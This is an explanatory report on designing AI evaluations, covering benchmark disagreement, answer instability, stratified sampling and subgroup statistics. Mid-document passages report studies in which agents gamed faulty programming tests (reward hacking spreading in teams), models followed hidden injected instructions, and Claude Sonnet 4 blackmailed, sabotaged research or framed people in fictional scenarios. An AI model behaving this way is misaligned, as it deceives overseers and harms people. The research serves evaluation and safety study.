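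The result also depends heavily on AgentDojo. Without it, the published scores on the other three benchmarks give a W of about 0.57, compared with an average of 0.33 expected by chance. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the hidden instructions in every AgentDojo case but in no InjecAgent case, although both benchmarks test for the same risk. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo result to very capable models following all instructions, including hidden ones. That doesn't explain why the same models ignored the hidden instructions in InjecAgent, so the AgentDojo scores need checking before anyone relies on them.

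Some disagreement among the four rankings is to be expected, because a model can be good at refusing harmful requests from its user and bad at ignoring hidden instructions. The disagreement is a reason not to treat a model's result on one benchmark as a measure of its safety in general, but it doesn't show that any of the benchmarks is faulty.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Separate results for each hazard can still miss failures scattered across all of them. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found such a pattern in *The Illusion of Robustness*, which tests whether irrelevant text changes a model's answers. They used tests of knowledge and reasoning, not safety benchmarks. They took 500 questions from one of these, a difficult multiple-choice test called MMLU-Pro, and placed ten long passages of meaningless made-up words before each question, one at a time. The model answered each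 question 20 times without a passage and 20 times with one, twice for each passage.

For question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the irrelevant text minus its accuracy without it. The average change over N questions is

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N.

Gains and losses cancel out in this figure. *Instability* prevents this by ignoring the direction of each change:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N.

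*Worst-tail degradation* measures the average loss on the questions where the text did the most harm. If the changes are sorted from the largest loss to the largest gain, and m is a tenth of the questions,

worst-tail degradation = −(Δ₍₁₎ + Δ₍₂₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎) / m.

Suppose a test has ten questions. With the irrelevant text, accuracy falls by 60 points on one, rises by 50 on another and stays the same on the other eight. The average change is only −1 point, but instability is (60 + 50) / 10 = 11 points and worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

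The table shows five models' results on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points. The first four answered without a separate reasoning step, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

| Model | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
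| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 26.2 points. GPT-4.1's average didn't change, but its accuracy on its worst-affected tenth fell by almost 20 points.

Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. A model that is right half the time might get 12 of 20 attempts right at first and 8 of 20 later, an apparent loss of 20 percentage points. Choosing the 10% of questions with the largest losses picks out many of these chance losses.

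To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used only the answers given without irrelevant text. For each question, they drew one random set of these answers to stand for "before" and another to stand for "after", so any difference between the two was due to chance. They repeated this 1,000 times. For GPT-5.4, chance alone produced an average worst-tail degradation of 10.6 points. The researchers subtracted this from the observed 36.8 points, leaving 26.2. The same correction lowers instability by 2.1, from 6.7 to 4.6.

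Subtracting the average noise removes its effect only approximately, so the researchers also used half of the attempts to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss. This split sampling gave a loss of 29.0 points for GPT-5.4 (confidence interval 19.9 to 38.1), so the large loss isn't an artifact of the subtraction.

The affected questions differ between models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes on the same questions averaged 0.00. Of the questions in either model's worst tenth, about 9% were in both, compared with 5% expected by chance. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because each model's own changes were fairly consistent between one half of its attempts and the other. A test designer therefore can't find the fragile questions with one model and use them to check the next. A model's results were somewhat more likely to change on questions it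 was already unsure about, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would be a gain or a loss.

Irrelevant web pages and earlier questions and answers also made GPT-5.4's answers unstable. Even ten tokens (short pieces of text) of made-up words had some effect. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before answering greatly reduced this instability but didn't eliminate it.

A safety benchmark could have the same weakness. Irrelevant text might make a model answer some dangerous requests that it used to refuse, and refuse others that it used to answer, without changing its average refusal rate. The study didn't test this, but evaluators could by running each prompt with and without irrelevant text.

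### The same model in a different situation

Most safety benchmarks test a model on its own, but companies increasingly have agents work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how working in teams affects cheating. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

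Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier submissions, 4% cheated when all the work they saw was honest, but 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. A benchmark that tested agents one at a time would give a rate of 7%. If agents did half their work alone and half in teams where they had seen an accepted cheat, the overall rate would be about 50%.

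Small changes in what agents saw also had a large effect on how often they cheated. Among agents with no cheat to copy, adding one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised the number who cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. When agents saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected, 34% still cheated.

The effect also varied by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, cheating spread on one problem, but on the next all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The results show that a model's behaviour when working alone can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a team, but they don't show how often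 real teams of agents cheat.

Training can also make a benchmark less informative about behaviour in other situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, describe an example in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average.

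The researchers then trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI resisted the temptation, and the rate fell to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much training material, to about 1%. Anyone who saw only the test score would have thought the training had almost solved the problem, but separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour, did not show a similar improvement.

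Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Training instead on examples in which the AI advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma improved the test score just as much with far less material, and gave better results on the audits. Evaluators therefore need some tests that look nothing like the training material. The audits cover only the situations their designers thought of, and most of the experiments used older, smaller Claude models.

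### The case for a single score

A single score still has advantages. Someone choosing between 20 chatbots can't easily compare 12 hazard grades for each. A single score also makes it harder for a developer to advertise its best category and ignore the rest, and gives the public a simple way to hold companies to account.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses an overall grade in this way, though it grades companies, not models. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts assessed nine companies in six areas. A headline can report that no major lab scored above C+, but it can't list 54 separate grades. Anthropic has the highest overall grade, but the overall grades don't show that OpenAI leads on risk assessment.

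A single score limits selective advertising less than it appears to, because a developer can still choose which benchmark to report. The maker of Grok 4.20 could truthfully advertise the best AgentDojo result of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested. A developer can also stay out of a benchmark. AILuminate's French results omit models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA because the companies had prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave out their results. Requiring every developer to report the same set of benchmarks would prevent more selective reporting than a single score does. Li and colleagues propose a common set of eight to ten.

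A benchmark can report both an overall score and separate ones. AILuminate gives an overall grade for quick comparisons, along with hazard grades for people who know how they will use the model. A company building a homework helper, for example, will care more about self-harm and sexual content than about financial advice. Publishing the overall score's weights before testing any models would stop a benchmark's designers from choosing weights that suit a favoured model.

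Safety benchmarks need a separate grade for results under attack, in addition to hazard grades. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in ordinary use, but all the models tested became less safe when the prompts included deliberate attempts to get around their safeguards.

A benchmark could also limit how much good results in some categories offset a bad one, for example by capping the overall grade at one level above the worst hazard grade. The model with the "Poor" grade for suicide and self-harm would then get "Fair" overall instead of "Very Good". Because a single category could determine the overall grade under this rule, each category would need enough prompts for its grade to be reliable.

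## Choosing task types, sample sizes and weights

In a *stratified evaluation*, researchers choose the task types in advance, then sample prompts, estimate effects and report results separately for each type. The separate results are useful only if the types distinguish between tasks that AI affects differently and each type has enough prompts.

### Starting from the decision

Suppose a telephone health line is deciding whether to give its nurses an AI assistant. If the managers must allow it on every call or on none, they need the average effect over the line's real mix of calls. If they can restrict it to certain kinds of call, they need the effect on each kind that a nurse can recognise before opening the assistant.

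Evaluators should decide the purpose of an evaluation before choosing tests, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They should then define what they are measuring, measure its components separately, and acknowledge what they leave out. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) give similar advice for AI that analyzes images of tissue samples in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*. Before collecting data, developers should describe every kind of image the system could encounter in its intended use.

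The designers can use that description to list the task types that need separate results. A type belongs on the list if AI might worsen results there while improving them on other types. This is most likely where the AI is less accurate than the person, so a small pilot that tests the AI and the person separately can suggest candidates. A type also belongs on the list if an error there would be especially serious, even if the AI is expected to do well on it.

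The designers should settle the list of task types before seeing results, and define each type by something they can know before the AI answers. A type such as "calls where the AI was wrong" would show harm almost by definition, and no nurse could use it to decide when to open the assistant. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes confirmatory evaluations, which test hypotheses stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which can only suggest hypotheses for later tests. The paper is about differences between groups of people, but the distinction applies equally to types of task.

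A confirmatory evaluation also has to separate each task type from other features that affect the result. If all the urgent calls in a test are long and all the routine ones are short, nobody can tell whether the AI does worse because of urgency or length. Including both long and short calls among the urgent and the routine ones solves this.

Every task also needs exactly one type, or the shares will add up to more than 100%. Real tasks often fit several types; Reynolds notes that one malicious prompt can combine several of the eight categories in that benchmark. One solution is to assign each task to the most serious type it fits.

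Combining features quickly produces too many types. Three subjects, three levels of urgency and two languages make 18 types, and each needs its own sample. But results for a combination can differ from results for each feature alone. Barocas and colleagues cite the Gender Shades study, in which programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or people with darker skin overall. They suggest concentrating on a few important groups, which for the health line could mean keeping only the combinations where staff have a specific reason to expect trouble.

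### Ways of grouping tasks

A task's subject is the easiest feature to record, and managers can easily turn it into a rule. But it may explain little of how AI's effects vary between tasks, as in the tests on business-school cases.

Grouping tasks by the skill they need reflects more closely why an AI succeeds or fails. Veracode's four weaknesses, for example, could be grouped by whether avoiding them may require knowing where some text came from. But people may group tasks by what is difficult for them rather than for the AI. Experts may also disagree about which skill a task needs, so at least two should sort a sample independently.

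Grouping cases by severity ensures that the test includes enough of those where mistakes matter most. But an AI can handle equally serious cases very differently, as ChatGPT Health did with a stroke and an asthma attack.

Evaluators can also group tasks by how likely the AI is to get them right, as predicted by its own stated confidence or by another model. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues tried this in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), using image recognition tests that people have to label before a model can be scored. On one set of images, grouping by predicted accuracy gave an equally precise overall score with about a tenth of the labels, but on another it saved no labels. The predictions needn't be accurate probabilities. Choi, Kuai and colleagues found in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) that overconfident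 models' ratings could still separate answers that were usually right from answers that were often wrong.

These groups make an overall score more precise, but they are hard to act on. A nurse can tell when a question is about medication, but not when the AI will probably get it wrong, unless the assistant displays a reliable confidence rating. The groups also change with each new model, and the AI's confident mistakes, which are the most dangerous, end up in the group with its best results.

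### Groups that no label captures

All these methods can miss a group that nobody thought to record. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their most striking example is a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They evaluated it by AUC, the chance that it gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

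| X-rays of collapsed lungs | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test already had one. The model did well on these already diagnosed patients but much worse on untreated ones, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports the same problem in another set of patients. The model performed poorly on collapsed lungs of any size if they had no drain, and its results improved as the share of cases with drains rose.

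Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden groups. One is to have experts write a fuller list of types and label the test cases by type. This showed that a model that found 98.1% of hip fractures overall found only 90.0% of subtle ones. This method can't find a group that the experts didn't think of.

Another method is to read the model's mistakes and look for a pattern, which is how a radiologist discovered the chest drains. Someone doing this may miss a pattern in a rare group that contributes only two or three errors.

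Software can also sort cases into clusters of similar ones and flag any cluster with many errors. On the chest X-rays, 84% of the collapsed lungs in a low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method barely separated the groups the researchers already knew about. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because it usually relies on the model's internal description of each image, and models learn in training to leave out details that seem irrelevant. If one of those details causes errors, the clusters may not reveal it. Recorded information about patients isn't enough either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures don't always match the records developers have.

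Once someone identifies a group of cases that an average hides, later studies can report it separately. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* does this for X-rays that show medical devices. With AI set to miss as little as possible, readers' sensitivity for cloudy areas in the lungs rose from 78.4% to 87.3% on X-rays with a device, and from 90.2% to 92.6% on those without one.

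Hidden groups probably exist in conversations too. ChatGPT Health's errors on diabetic ketoacidosis all came when the message included test results and vital signs. Sorting cases by disease or urgency would not reveal this pattern. A sensible design therefore reserves part of the sample for researchers to search for unexpected groups, which they can then check on cases they haven't used.

### How many samples each type needs

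A test that finds no failures doesn't prove that a model never fails. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that it passes n prompts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the *rule of three*:

upper 95% limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes all 300 prompts in a test, its failure rate is probably below 1%. But if the test has 30 prompts for each of ten hazards, the failure rate for each hazard is only known to be probably below 10%. A model that fails on 9% of prompts about self-harm would still pass all 30 about 6% of the time. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% for every hazard takes 300 prompts per hazard, or 3,000 in all, with no failures.

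The rule assumes that the prompts are independent. Reynolds's pilot produced 54 responses by sending 18 prompts to each of three models. Reynolds therefore bases the margins of error on 18 independent items rather than 54, which makes the margins much wider. Similarly, rewording 30 prompts ten times each would give much less information than 300 different prompts.

When some answers are wrong, the evaluator can choose the sample size by deciding how wide a confidence interval is acceptable, as Homeyer and colleagues recommend. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government guidance from ISED, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%. If those 100 questions were split equally among ten task types, a type with eight of ten answers right would have an interval of about 49% to 94%.

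Measuring the *effect* of AI takes more data, because both groups' results are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₀ and p₁, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

For a fall from 50% to 30%, this gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04 = 90. More exact formulas give slightly higher numbers, so roughly 95 people or tasks per group is a reasonable target. Ten task types would need about 950 per group. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about four times as many, because the difference is half as large.

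One person can do tasks of several types, so a study of ten types doesn't necessarily need ten times as many participants. But several tasks of the same type provide less information when one person does them all than when different people do them, since a nurse who does badly on one call tends to do badly on others.

### Reweighting to the mix in use

Suppose the health line randomly decides on each call whether the nurse may use the assistant, and doctors later judge whether the advice was right. The trial covers three types of call, with 500 calls per type in each group.

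| Type of call | Right without AI | Right with AI | Effect in points (95% interval) | Share of trial | Share of real calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication questions | 60% | 80% | +20 (14.5 to 25.5) | 33.3% | 10% |
| New symptoms | 85% | 75% | −10 (−14.9 to −5.1) | 33.3% | 70% |
| Aftercare | 80% | 85% | +5 (0.3 to 9.7) | 33.3% | 20% |

The pooled result of the trial is a gain of (20 − 10 + 5) / 3 = 5 points. Post-stratification replaces the trial's shares with those of real calls:

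overall effect = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ = 0.1 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = −4 points.

Its variance is

w₁²V₁ + w₂²V₂ + w₃²V₃,

where V for each type is [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / n, a and b are the success rates with and without AI, and n is the number of calls of that type in each group. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. It runs from 2.1 to 7.9 for the pooled result and from −7.6 to −0.4 for the reweighted one. A manager who used the pooled result would give nurses the assistant for every call, and the line's advice would probably get worse. Allowing it only for medication questions and aftercare would raise accuracy by about 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 points.

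Reweighting corrects the proportions of the types but not the choice of tasks within them. If the trial's medication questions were unusually easy, the +20 will be wrong for real calls whatever its weight. Reweighting also can't estimate the effect for a type with no data, such as the tasks that METR's developers withheld.

### Dividing the sample between types

The health line could have divided its 1,500 calls per group differently. *Equal allocation* gives every type the same number of calls. *Proportional allocation* follows the real mix. *Neyman allocation* gives each type a number of calls proportional to its share of that mix times the standard deviation of its results, which makes the overall estimate as precise as possible. For this trial, that standard deviation is the square root of a(1 − a) + b(1 − b).

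| Allocation | Calls per group (medication, symptoms, aftercare) | Margin of error, overall | Medication | Symptoms | Aftercare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 500, 500, 500 | ±3.6 | ±5.5 | ±4.9 | ±4.7 |
| Proportional | 150, 1,050, 300 | ±2.9 | ±10.1 | ±3.4 | ±6.1 |
| Neyman | 168, 1,046, 286 | ±2.9 | ±9.6 | ±3.4 | ±6.2 |
| 400 each, the rest proportional | 430, 610, 460 | ±3.3 | ±6.0 | ±4.5 | ±4.9 |

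Proportional and Neyman allocation give almost the same result because the three types have similar standard deviations. Both improve the overall estimate but nearly double the margin of error for medication questions. The allocation in the last row is better for an evaluation that has to report every type. It gives each type at least 400 calls and divides the remaining 300 according to the real mix.

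Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated checking 200 of GPT-5.5's answers to a knowledge test, grouped by the model's confidence. The typical error in the estimate of the model's overall accuracy was 4.56 points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional and 2.41 with Neyman. Equal allocation did badly because it used many of the checks on small groups, while most of the answers were in a few large ones.

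Neyman allocation also depends on standard deviations that nobody knows in advance. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) found that two simple ways of estimating them from a small pilot could increase the mean squared error more than tenfold. Its own method, which updates the estimates after every sample, avoided this, but on a collection of real online comments it reduced the error by only 7% to 14% compared with equal allocation. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default because it is never less precise than a simple random sample of the same size, while Neyman allocation with bad estimates can be.

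Neyman allocation has a more serious drawback in safety tests. If a model passes all 20 pilot prompts about self-harm, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the method assigns no more prompts to self-harm. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025) warns that a group's sample can fall to zero in this way. By the rule of three, 20 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%, so each task type needs a minimum number of prompts.

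According to Morikawa and colleagues, the best sample size for a task type is also inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per observation. If a specialist's review of a medication call costs four times as much as a review of other calls, the overall estimate is most precise with half as many medication calls as Neyman allocation would assign.

### Estimating the mix in use

Finding each task type's real share requires sorting a random sample of real tasks by type. Homeyer and colleagues suggest collecting every case over a long enough period, such as a year. For the health line, a year would include both the flu season and the summer. This sample should be separate from the one that measures the effects, because the trial deliberately includes extra calls of the rarer types. Public data can substitute for private logs, though a company's own users may ask for different things.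 Yu and colleagues took their shares from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

The sample of real calls adds its own uncertainty. If M calls determine the weights, the variance of the overall effect increases by approximately

[w₁(Δ₁ − Δ)² + w₂(Δ₂ − Δ)² + w₃(Δ₃ − Δ)²] / M,

where Δ is the overall effect. With 1,000 calls, this hardly changes the health line's interval. With 100, the interval widens to between −8.1 and +0.1, and the line can no longer be confident that the assistant does harm overall.

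Sorting thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so companies may use an AI classifier, whose mistakes matter most for rare types. Suppose it labels 3% of conversations as emergencies. It recognises 90% of real emergencies but also mislabels 2% of everything else. The true share is then

(0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1.1%,

so the uncorrected figure is nearly three times too high. Choi and colleagues use the same correction to estimate a model's accuracy from an AI judge's verdicts. It requires people to check enough conversations to measure the classifier's error rates precisely. If the rate of mislabelling were 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected share would fall to about 0.6%.

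The mix also changes as people learn where AI helps. Suppose the nurses can now choose when to use the assistant, and after a few months they use it on 90% of medication questions, 20% of calls about new symptoms and half of aftercare calls. Medication questions then make up 27% of the assistant's work, though they are only 10% of calls. Even if the assistant doesn't improve and its effect on each type stays the same, the average effect per use rises from −4 points, when nurses used it on everything, to (0.09 × 20 − 0.14 × 10 + 0.10 × 5) / 0.33 = +2.7 points.

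Logs of AI use can't supply the weights for a decision about all calls, because they leave out the calls on which nurses chose not to use AI. People may also take on different work, like the programmers who began attempting tasks better suited to AI agents, so the weights for a decision about future use need updating. But an evaluator who compares two versions of an assistant should apply the same weights to both, or a change in the mix of tasks could look like a change in quality.

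Deliberate misuse is harder to weight. An attacker who finds that a model refuses most types of dangerous request but answers one will keep making that one. Each type's share of past requests is then a poor predictor of future harm, and the result for the type the model refuses least often is more relevant than any average.

### What to report

The health line's report would need the following:

- **The decision and the comparison:** whether nurses should have the assistant on all calls, compared with their usual resources.
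- **Each type's result:** the success rates, the effect with its interval, and the number of calls in each group.
- **The weights:** 10%, 70% and 20%, with the source and dates of the calls behind them.
- **The overall effect:** −4 points on the real mix of calls, with an interval of −7.6 to −0.4.
- **The worst type:** new symptoms, where the assistant lowered accuracy by 10 points.
- **The untested types:** emergencies, for example, if the trial left them out because nurses must transfer those calls at once.

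The report should also say which types the researchers chose before seeing the results. Chance will often make the worst of many types look worse than it is, so readers need to know how many types the researchers examined. If an AI judge did the grading, the report should give its agreement with human graders on each type.

Evaluators can calculate how far an untested type could change the overall result. Choi and colleagues do this for unchecked answers by assuming first that all are wrong, then that all are right. The assistant's effect on emergency calls to the health line must lie between −100 and +100 points. If emergencies are 2% of calls, including them would put the overall estimate between 0.98 × (−4) − 2 = −5.9 and 0.98 × (−4) + 2 = −1.9 points, before allowing for sampling error. They can't change the sign of the estimate, but the assistant could still be getting every emergency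 wrong, which only a separate test would reveal.

Barocas and colleagues recommend publishing the reasons for each design choice. Existing formats such as model cards (short documents that describe a model's performance and limits) may help with this. ISED adds that evaluators should disclose any ties to the developer. In tests of misuse, however, a public report that names the worst task type also shows attackers where to try. ISED advises sharing such details only with the developer and trusted bodies such as government institutes, and giving the public a general description of the test.

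## Estimating effects for each task type without being misled by noise

A serious objection to reporting a separate result for each task type is that, if researchers divide a study finely enough, AI will seem to do harm on some type even if it helps with all of them. Suppose AI raises success by 5 percentage points on each of ten types, and each estimate has a *standard error* (the typical size of its chance error) of 5 points. Each estimate then has a 16% chance of falling below zero, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%.

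### How chance findings misled doctors

*Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Within a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 without it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. To show how unreliable subgroup results are, the researchers divided the patients by astrological sign. Aspirin appeared to halve deaths among Capricorns but to do nothing for people born under Libra or Gemini, of whom 150 died with aspirin and 147 without it.

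Regulators have acted on weak evidence about a subgroup. A 1978 trial tested whether aspirin prevented strokes in 585 patients, only 179 of them women. The results suggested that aspirin didn't help women who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the US Food and Drug Administration therefore approved aspirin after such attacks for men only, and didn't include women until 1998. A false finding that AI doesn't help with one type of task could likewise lead a company to withhold a useful system from that work for years.

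### Criteria for believing a difference

Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, drew on 150 publications and a panel of experts to produce a checklist for such claims. They think that only a minority of the differences claimed in medicine are real. For a single randomized trial, the checklist has five main questions:

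- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does a statistical test of the difference suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
- Did the researchers examine only a few features, or allow for the number they examined?
- If the feature is a matter of degree, such as age or length, did they avoid an arbitrary cut-off?

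TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after experimenting with METR's data, so that re-analysis does badly on the last question. The Kenyan trial does better because its researchers planned to compare stronger and weaker businesses. But the p-value for the difference was 0.02, and under the checklist anything above 0.01 counts as fairly weak evidence against chance.

Earlier evidence is easier to gather for AI than for a drug, because evaluators can test an AI system alone on each type of task before a trial begins. If those tests predicted harm on one type of task, an apparent reversal there is much more credible than one nobody expected.

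### Testing the difference between two types

Suppose AI raises success by 10 points on drafting letters and 6 points on summarising reports, each with a standard error of 4. The gain on letters is statistically significant (p = 0.01) and the gain on summaries is not (p = 0.13). This is weak evidence that AI helps with letters but not with summaries, because the two effects differ by only 4 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7. If the true effects were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about half the time (p = 0.48).

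Claiming that the effects differ therefore requires testing the difference itself, with an *interaction test*. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* recommended this to cancer researchers, but researchers still sometimes skip the test. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the likely reasons so many studies with too few participants appear to find interactions.

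Even an interaction test can't establish that AI helps with one type of task and has no effect on another, because no amount of data can show that an effect is exactly zero (*Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions*). Hudson and Shojaie (2020) propose in that paper to test instead whether one effect is larger than the other by some chosen multiple.

Testing whether AI's effect differs between task types, known as an interaction test, takes a lot of data. Suppose a trial divides N tasks equally into four groups, with two types of task each done with and without AI, and the results have standard deviation σ. The average effect compares two halves of the data, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The difference in effect between the two types compares four quarters of the data, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore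 takes four times as many tasks as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

The table applies these formulas to tasks that people complete about half the time, for an 80% chance of detection.

| What researchers want to detect | True effects on the two types | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| An average effect of 10 points | +10 and +10 | 780 |
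| A difference of 10 points | +15 and +5 | 3,100 |
| A difference of 5 points | +12.5 and +7.5 | 12,500 |
| A difference of 40 points | +20 and −20 | 200 |

The last row shows that a large sign reversal takes far less data to detect than a modest difference in size, which is good news for safety research. Small studies of modest differences are misleading. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference half as large, according to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). When such a study does find a significant difference, its estimate is on average more than three times the true value.

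### Testing for a sign reversal

An interaction test can't distinguish effects of +30 and +10 from effects of +10 and −10, since the difference is 20 points in both cases. Gail and Simon's test checks specifically for a reversal, where AI helps on some types of task and harms on others. The test divides each type's estimated effect by its standard error and squares the result. It then adds up the squares separately for the types where AI seems to help and those where it seems to harm. The test statistic, Q, is the smaller of the two sums, because a reversal requires evidence of both help and harm.

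Suppose the estimates are +20 with a standard error of 5 and −20 with a standard error of 10. The sums are (20/5)² = 16 and (20/10)² = 4, so Q, the smaller of the two, is 4. This exceeds 2.71, the critical value for two types at the 5% level, so there is significant evidence that AI helps with one type and harms the other.

SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives the p-value for any number of types, k:

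p = Σ P(χ²ₕ > Q) × B(h), for h from 1 to k − 1.

Here P(χ²ₕ > Q) is the chance that a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom exceeds Q, and B(h) is the chance of getting h heads in k − 1 coin tosses. With two types, the formula reduces to ½ P(χ²₁ > Q), which is 0.023 in the example.

The critical value rises with the number of types, to 4.23 for three and 10.99 for ten. If the −20 were the only negative result among ten types, Q would still be 4, but the p-value would be 0.47, because one result two standard errors below zero is not unusual among that many types.

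For the telephone health line, the sums are about 54 for medication questions and aftercare together and 16 for new symptoms. Q is the smaller sum, 16, which is far above the threshold of 4.23, so chance is very unlikely to explain the reversal. Q is only about 0.35 for the Stanford programmers' apparent gain on the C task.

The formula assumes that the estimates are independent, which may not be true if the same people do every type of task. For two types, this rarely matters. *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (Miller, Molinari and Stoye, 2024) recommends an equivalent rule, concluding that there is a reversal if the estimates have opposite signs and each is at least 1.64 standard errors from zero. It shows that this rule remains valid unless the correlation between the two estimates is below about −0.75.

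The test often misses real reversals, so nobody should treat a non-significant result as evidence that AI is safe on every type of task. If the true effects are +20 and −20, a trial needs about 420 tasks for an 80% chance of a significant result, roughly twice as many as an interaction test needs. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the standard tests for reversals as "not very powerful" and lists several alternatives. Researchers should choose the test before seeing the results, because the choice can change the conclusion. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports that Gail and Simon's test gives p = 0.088 on the data in their own paper, while a newer test gives 0.040.

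### Correcting for many tests

If AI had no effect on any type of task, each test at the 5% level would still have a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 34% with eight independent tests and 64% with twenty (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009, *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*).

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so with ten task types, each would need a p-value below 0.005. A less strict approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Gelman and colleagues compare the two using data from a programme for premature babies at eight sites. Seven sites had significant effects without correction, six when controlling the false discovery rate and five with Bonferroni.

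In a safety evaluation, strict corrections for multiple comparisons make real harm harder to detect. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting harm on a given task type, a Bonferroni correction for ten types lowers that chance to about 50%. A better approach is to test in two stages. Evaluators can first flag suspicious types without any correction, then collect new data on only those types and correct for the number they retest. A false alarm in the first stage then leads to some extra testing instead of a wrong conclusion.

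### Borrowing information from other types

Partial pooling changes the estimates themselves. It pulls the estimate for each type towards a common mean, and pulls noisy estimates further:

partially pooled estimate = w × (the type's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (common mean),

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

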